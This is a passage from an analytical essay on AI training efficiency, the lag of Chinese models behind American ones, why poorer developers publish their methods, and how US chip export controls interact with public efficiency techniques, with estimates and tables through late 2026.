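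Others think Epoch AI underestimates what poorer developers can do for themselves. Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic, who write the newsletter Exponential View, visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics organizations in 2026. Their essay, translated by Huxiu as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), compares Chinese developers to Toyota, which learned to build better cars for less because steel and capital were scarce in postwar Japan.

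Azhar and Petrovic estimate that China has an eighth of America's AI compute. They calculate that at the end of 2025, Chinese developers had about as much training compute as American developers had in mid-2023. On that basis, Chinese models should have been at least two years behind, but they were only six to eight months behind. They conclude that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much out of each unit of compute as scaling laws predict.

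Much of that surprise comes from assuming that training efficiency stays constant. A Chinese developer with 2023 levels of compute can use the published methods of 2025. If effective compute grows 11.5-fold a year, as in the estimates Fogelson and colleagues used, an eight-fold gap in compute produces a lag of only about ten months. A lag of six to eight months corresponds to a 3.4-fold to 5.1-fold gap in effective compute, so with eight times less compute, Chinese developers would have to be only 1.6 to 2.4 times as efficient as American ones to explain it.

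The advantage could be larger, because Chinese companies use more of their chips to serve customers and divide the rest among more developers. If the gap in training compute were 16-fold, the advantage would be 3.1-fold to 4.7-fold. Either range would include the effects of distillation and of tuning models to the tests, so it would be an upper limit on what Chinese developers gained from better methods.

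The essay has stronger evidence that Chinese developers build on one another's work. In May 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which cut the memory needed to store keys and values by more than 93%. Moonshot used it in Kimi K2 fourteen months later, and Zhipu and Ant Group have since adopted it. Xiaomi built one of its models with two of DeepSeek's efficiency techniques.

Suppose four poorer developers each find a different technique with a multiplier of 1.5, and the savings multiply when the techniques are combined. If each keeps its technique secret, each has 1.5 times its original effective compute, and a richer developer's tenfold lead falls to 6.7-fold. If all four publish and use each other's techniques, each has about 5.1 times its original effective compute. The richer developer's lead then falls to about twofold if it ignores their work, but stays tenfold if it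 adopts all four techniques. Sharing makes all four much more capable, but it narrows the leader's advantage only if the leader is slow to copy them.

Developers that spend more on compute gain more money from saving it. A 20% saving is worth $1 billion to a company that spends $5 billion on compute and $40 million to one that spends $200 million. Leaders can also turn the saving into a better model, as Amodei says they do. Azhar and Petrovic, however, think American developers have less incentive to save compute because they have so much of it. A poorer developer may try harder because it can't afford more chips, while a leader can put its engineers to work on a larger cluster instead.

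Scarcity is only one reason for the Chinese focus on efficiency. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes it to the government's priorities as well as limited compute and capital. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* traces some of DeepSeek's skill to its parent, the trading firm High-Flyer. High-frequency traders compete on speed and work hard to get the most from their computers, so DeepSeek inherited expertise that most compute-poor developers lack.

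Scarce compute may affect what kinds of techniques researchers find more than how many they find. Barnett expects researchers with tight compute limits to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and favor techniques that help smaller systems. Such techniques would slightly narrow the gap between developers with more compute and those with less, even if everyone adopted them.

### Why poorer developers publish and richer ones mostly don't

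Suppose one developer has ten times as much compute as another, each finds a different technique that halves the compute it needs, and the savings multiply when the techniques are combined. The ratio of their effective compute then depends on whether each developer publishes its technique.

| | Poorer developer publishes | Poorer developer keeps its technique secret |
|---|---|---|
| Richer developer publishes | 10 | 5 |
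| Richer developer keeps its technique secret | 20 | 10 |

A developer that cared only about this ratio would keep its techniques secret whatever the other developer did. But many poorer developers publish and most richer ones don't, the combination that gives the richer developer its biggest lead. The poorer developers must be getting something else from publishing.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued in a 2024 interview that secrecy gives only temporary protection when technology changes quickly, and that his company's lasting advantage is its team and what the team has learned. In his view, DeepSeek loses little by publishing, and it earns respect and appeals to engineers, who like to see others follow their work. That appeal matters to a company that can't match American salaries. Publication can also help individual researchers, as Jordan's move to OpenAI suggests.

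Rich companies publish when they expect to gain from it. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that releasing Meta's models would let outside developers improve them and would make them safer by exposing them to scrutiny. Epoch AI notes that Meta has since moved toward keeping its best models closed, at least at first. Releasing a model's weights differs from publishing the method behind it, but the commercial reasoning is similar.

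OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training method, citing competition and safety. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets.

Patents offer AI companies little protection when they publish. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) quotes Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas, who contrasts AI with the drug industry, where a company can publish a discovery and still patent it. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cites the transformer as a warning. Google published it in 2017 and patented parts of it, but nobody pays Google to use it.

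The same article reports a study of 317 AI start-ups that had reached a value of over $1 billion. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his team found that more than half had never led a scientific paper. OpenAI received almost 40% of the citations in the study, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. The team did not count blog posts or technical reports on company websites, so the study misses much of what AI developers disclose.

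Within China, too, the company with the most compute is the most secretive. Azhar and Petrovic describe ByteDance, which has far more money and chips than the start-ups, as the main exception to the country's open culture. Alibaba releases many models but keeps its best ones closed. Openness therefore seems to depend more on a company's resources than on its nationality. If DeepSeek raises the money it wants and its budget approaches OpenAI's, it will have more reason to keep its methods secret. The smaller Chinese developers that now reuse those methods would lose the most if it did.

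## Export controls on chips when efficiency techniques are public

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but anyone in China can download Muon. Supporters of the controls argue that public efficiency gains make chips more valuable, so the controls matter more. Opponents argue that the controls are self-defeating because scarce chips drive Chinese developers to become more efficient.

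### The controls in December 2026

The controls date from 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, revised them a year later. According to Amodei, the 2023 changes ended sales of Nvidia's H800, a chip the original rules had allowed. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a license to supply Chinese companies' operations in other countries. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May.

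In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed part of the export controls. The bureau now judges each application to export the Nvidia H200 and weaker chips to China individually, instead of presuming that it will deny them. Chinese buyers can receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they are exported. The bureau still presumes that it will deny applications for stronger chips.

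Until recently, Chinese developers could also rent chips that they couldn't buy, from data centers in countries such as Malaysia. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule filed on 16 November and in force since 19 November, restricts this. Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centers that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. It also requires licenses for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the agency sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt from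 this requirement if the exporter reports the transaction.

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s in one data center or several linked data centers. Running at a third of their rated speed for 90 days, that many chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly two-thirds of the estimated compute used to train Kimi K2.

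Efficiency techniques gradually loosen any fixed limit of this kind. If training became three times as efficient each year, then in two years the same 760 chips could train a model that would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods. The agency would have to cut the threshold to a ninth of its current level to keep Chinese renters at today's level of capability.

Federal agencies have also accused six Chinese companies of distillation. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists a distillation crackdown among the pressures on Chinese developers. Anthropic has separately accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of it. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek needed to distill R1. None of the main changes in the November rule concerns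 distillation, which requires access to a model but not to the chips it runs on.

The export rules mostly don't cover published research. Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, which also contain the chip controls, excludes unclassified technology and software that anyone can freely obtain and share, for example through a library or a public website. Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Some encryption software remains controlled even after publication, but the regulations make no such exception for AI training methods. Jordan therefore needed no license to post Muon's code.

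The government tried to control trained models through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses to export the weights of certain advanced models, but not weights that were already public. The agency never enforced it, and the November rule formally repealed it.

### Amodei's case for stricter controls

Amodei was responding to claims that DeepSeek's success had shown the controls to be pointless. His argument has five premises:

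1. When training becomes more efficient, leading companies build better models and don't spend less.
2. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.
3. American companies will have that many chips, but China can get them only from abroad, because its own chips will not be competitive soon.
4. Well-enforced controls can keep millions of chips out of China, even if tens of thousands get through.
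5. A temporary American lead could become a lasting one, because AI systems will help to build better AI systems.

Published techniques don't weaken this argument, because Amodei expected both American and Chinese companies to apply DeepSeek's methods to much larger training runs. If the controls leave a Chinese developer with 100,000 chips and an American one with a million, a public technique that doubles what every chip can do makes the shortfall of 900,000 chips equivalent to 1.8 million chips under the old method. In that sense, the Chinese developer loses more computing power for each missing chip than before.

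The ratio between the two developers is still ten to one. After publication, the controls matter more on a measure such as task length, where an equal multiplier widens the gap, and slightly less on loss. Amodei's reasoning shows that shared efficiency gains are no reason to lift the controls, but his stronger claim that the gains make the controls more important depends on the measure.

Amodei also denied that DeepSeek's efficiency came from scarcity. He guessed that training costs were falling about four-fold a year, so matching a model that American companies had trained 9 to 12 months earlier should have cost three or four times less. He thought DeepSeek-V3 was worse than those models by about a factor of two in compute, which made a cost eight times lower "totally normal". He also cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, and guessed that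 the major American companies had only two or three times as many. With that many chips, DeepSeek is a poor example of how a severe shortage affects a developer.

Amodei's prediction about American companies came true early. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had the equivalent of more than a million H100s by the end of 2025. His premise that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion has held up less well. The news site The Information has reported that ties between Nvidia's former chief executive and an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, enabled more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. At the price implied by Amodei's figures, $7 billion would buy about 350,000 Hopper chips, seven times DeepSeek's reported stock. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed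 and six other Southeast Asian entities to its list of restricted buyers only on 23 November 2026, after months of delay.

Theft could also weaken export controls. A LessWrong commenter on the post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected that China could probably steal the first models of the kind Amodei describes almost immediately, but conceded that China might then lack the chips to run enough copies. Muon wouldn't help with that shortage, because it saves compute in training, not inference.

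By late 2026, the debate centered on whether AI would soon build its own successors. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and its allies argue that the United States has a short time to use its compute lead. They also want to limit the pace of frontier development, but say the country can safely do so only if export controls slow China at the same time.

### The case that controls defeat themselves

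Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made an opposing case in the same month as Amodei, arguing that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress because engineers in China are finding ways to do more with limited computing resources. This would erode the controls only if scarcity leads Chinese developers to savings they would not otherwise have found, the savings are large compared with the compute they are missing, and American developers do not benefit from them equally.

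Publication mainly affects the last of these conditions. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods, so when developers in China find a more efficient method because chips are scarce, developers in California can soon use it too, and it no longer makes up for the chip shortage.

The opponents' argument doesn't depend on this condition if it concerns a fixed capability, such as helping to design a weapon. Compute savings that everyone shares still bring that capability within reach of a developer with few chips.

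It is hard to tell how many of the efficiency gains come from chip scarcity. Muon did not come from scarcity, since Jordan and Bernstein developed it for a speed contest on eight H100s and American export rules gave them no reason to economize. Moonshot's work on scaling up Muon is a more plausible example, but any company would want to halve its training costs.

Chinese developers have mostly described the shortage as a burden. In his 2024 interview, DeepSeek's Liang said that the company's problem was the ban on high-end chips and had never been money. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of this gap to model design and training and half to less efficient use of data. By then, almost two years of controls had evidently not put Chinese developers ahead in efficiency,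 although DeepSeek released V3 only five months later.

Later statements also describe a shortage of computing power. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to its smaller amount of training compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing resources, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. Executives may stress the shortage to win government support or to lower expectations. Still, if these accounts are right, the controls were limiting Chinese developers in ways that better methods had not overcome.

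Another argument against tighter export controls is about chips rather than algorithms, and it would hold even if nobody published another efficiency technique. According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, believes tighter controls would hasten China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American technology. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) similarly cites experts who say the latest restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own.

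### How long a shortage delays a capability

Suppose a capability takes R times as much compute as a follower has, and better methods cut the requirement p-fold each year. If the follower's compute stays constant, it can train a model with that capability after

t = ln R / ln p

years. Estimates of p vary widely, so the table gives results for five of them. Its last column shows the effect of stricter controls that double a ten-fold shortfall.

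| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Ten-fold shortfall | Twenty-fold shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Experiments with public recipes and text from 2019 to 2025 | 5.1 years | 6.6 years |
| 1.68-fold | A 2020 estimate by Amodei's team | 4.4 years | 5.8 years |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI's average for the deep learning era | 2.1 years | 2.7 years |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess in January 2025 | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
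| 10-fold | Epoch AI's central guess in 2026, including better data | 1.0 years | 1.3 years |

Export controls delay a follower less when efficiency improves faster. Doubling the compute shortfall delays the follower by 18 months if efficiency grows 1.57-fold a year, by about 8 months if it grows 3-fold, and by less than 4 months if it grows 10-fold. Opponents are therefore right that rapid public progress weakens the controls when the aim is to keep China from reaching a fixed capability.

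The delays are shorter still if the follower can get more chips. If its compute doubles every year, a tenfold shortfall takes 1.3 years to make up at the 3-fold rate and 2.0 years at the 1.57-fold rate. Controls that only slow the growth of China's compute will therefore delay a capability by less than the table shows.

The leader also improves while the follower works to match its earlier model. Suppose the leader has 10²⁶ FLOP and the follower 10²⁵, and both use techniques that become three times as efficient each year. After 2.1 years the follower can match the leader's original model, but the leader now has the equivalent of 10²⁷ FLOP and is still ten times ahead. The follower would catch up only if the leader stopped adopting new methods or the follower's methods improved faster than the leader's.

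American export rules aim both to preserve the country's lead and to limit dangerous uses of AI. The January rule on H200 chips refers to maintaining the country's "technological superiority". The November rule also cites the risk that AI could help to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. A model may become dangerous in these ways long before it is the best in the world, and shared efficiency gains let developers build such a model sooner because training it takes less compute.

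These results change if techniques save more at larger budgets. Suppose a year's techniques triple the leader's effective compute, with savings that grow as budget to the power 0.1. A follower with a tenth of the compute would gain only 2.4-fold. If this happened every year, the follower would need 2.7 years instead of 2.1 to reach the leader's original capability, and the leader's ten-fold advantage would grow to almost 16-fold within two years. Chip controls would then both reduce the follower's compute and make published techniques less useful to it. Techniques that favor small budgets, as better data filtering may, would help the follower more than the leader. With an exponent of −0.05, the follower would need 1.9 years, and the leader's advantage would shrink to about eight-fold in two years.

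Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement of chip export controls to double the compute gap between the United States and China from 6-fold to 12-fold in 2027. A secret American technique that halved the compute needed for the same result would widen the effective gap just as much, until a Chinese developer discovered or learned of it. Keeping Muon secret would have had a drawback, because American developers such as Arcee AI would have lost the improvements made by the Chinese developer Moonshot if the exchange had stopped.

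### The lag since 2024

Three sources measure how far Chinese or freely available models trail the best American ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, starts from the day a developer publicly released a model's weights and counts back to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had an equal or higher score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on task length.

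| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones (Epoch AI) | From 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Raschka) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Best open-weight models behind closed ones (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Kimi K3 (Raschka) | Summer 2026 | 95 days |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, by task length (Mozilla) | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
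| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the best open-weight model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The lag seems to have shrunk, but the figures aren't fully comparable. Not all open-weight models are Chinese, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. Across the three Chinese models that Raschka singles out, the lag fell from 130 days to 95 and then 64, but these are selected releases. A model's lag is also shortest at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days in the 29 days after its release, and will keep growing until a better Chinese model replaces it.

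The estimated gap between two countries' models depends on the method of comparison, because developers release models only every few weeks or months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that a follower's model can be compared with the leader's next better model, with its next worse one, or with a smooth curve through all the leader's models. Suppose American models score 300 in January and 330 in July, and a Chinese model scores 315 in September. The Chinese model is two months behind the better American model and eight months behind the worse one. Raschka's method would give two months, the lowest of the three estimates.

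Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to use a single set of tests for all past models, because every test belongs to a particular era. Stanford University's AI Index puts the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). This difference in performance can't be converted into a lag in months without knowing how fast scores rise.

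Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months can be converted into a gap in effective compute in two ways. The lag means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, which corresponds to about 3.4 times as much effective compute using Whitfill and colleagues' exponent for task length. Alternatively, if effective compute grows 11.5-fold a year, as Fogelson and colleagues assumed, the lag corresponds to about 2.4 times as much. Both figures are well below the 6-fold gap in total compute at the start of Rhodium Group's enforcement scenario.

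Forecasts from November 2026 suggest a longer lag. Ahmed reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. AFP says that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot had been getting closer to their American rivals but that the tighter restrictions could slow them. Some Chinese developers had already doubted that the gap was narrowing, and Epoch AI quotes Zhipu's Tang Jie as saying that it might be widening.

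Rhodium Group's scenarios suggest how much enforcement could change the compute gap between the United States and China. If both countries use identical methods and effective compute grows 11.5-fold a year, a 6-fold gap corresponds to a lag of about 9 months and a 12-fold gap to about 12 months. These conversions are rough, since Rhodium compares whole countries and not individual developers. In the strict scenario, the gap by 2030 is 17-fold if China struggles to make its own chips and 5-fold if it does well. Under a more permissive policy that let Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud providers, the gaps would be 5-fold and 3-fold respectively. China's success at making chips therefore matters about as much by 2030 as American policy.

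The evidence so far doesn't clearly support either side. The lag did not grow in 2025 or 2026, even though Amodei expected the difference in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of data centers. But he predicted a large American lead only if the government enforced the controls well, and the Megaspeed case suggests that it did not. Raschka also points out that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

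Opponents can cite the shrinking lag as a sign that the controls failed. To show that the controls sped China up, they would have to show that Chinese developers would have done worse with more chips and the same published methods. These figures give no evidence of that. Shaoyu Yuan of New York University told the Associated Press that the strategy had been effective in slowing Chinese companies, as Chan (2026) reports in *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China*. His claim also depends on a judgment about what would have happened without the controls.

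Access to chips isn't the only factor in how far a model trails the frontier. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the proprietary frontier, almost three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, while Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is a start-up in China, which can't freely import them. Amazon may have given Ergo only a small part of its compute, though, so the comparison doesn't prove that Moonshot's methods are better.

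### Efficiency and the other ways around the controls

A Chinese developer can make up for missing chips in several ways, and only published techniques help its American rivals as well.

| Route | What the Chinese developer gains | Does it help American leaders too? | American policy in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published techniques | More from each chip | Yes | Generally outside export law |
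| H200 chips under license | More chips | No | Case-by-case decisions and a cap on volume |
| Smuggled chips | More chips | No | More restricted buyers, and licenses for five more countries |
| Rented chips abroad | More compute | No | License requirement since 19 November |
| Distillation | The same ability for less training compute | No | Accusations and a reported crackdown |
| Chinese-made chips | More chips | No | Tighter limits on foreign factories that serve Chinese designers |

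A short lag can have different causes. Suppose American developers have eight times as much compute as Chinese developers can buy legally, and everyone uses the same published methods. At 11.5-fold annual growth, the lag is about ten months. If smuggled and rented chips raise Chinese compute by half, and distillation doubles what that compute can achieve, the effective gap falls to 2.7-fold and the lag to just under five months. The lag would be the same if Chinese developers had neither the extra chips nor distillation, but had private methods three times as efficient as the American ones.

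Ending the smuggling, renting and distillation would return the lag to ten months in one case and do nothing in the other. Real figures for these routes are mostly missing, because smugglers hide their sales, Chinese companies seldom say where they rent chips, and no developer has an interest in admitting how much it distilled. Even the best-known case, DeepSeek's stock of chips, is uncertain. Amodei wrote that any H100s among them must have been smuggled, but he also noted Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek's advances complied fully with the controls.

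The November rule may help separate the causes, because it takes away rented chips but leaves Muon and other public techniques available. Any effect will take time to appear, since data centers have until February to get licenses and Chinese developers keep the chips they already own. If the lag grows during 2027, rented compute was probably important. But a crackdown on distillation in the same months would also lengthen the lag, and a rise in Chinese chip production could hide both effects.
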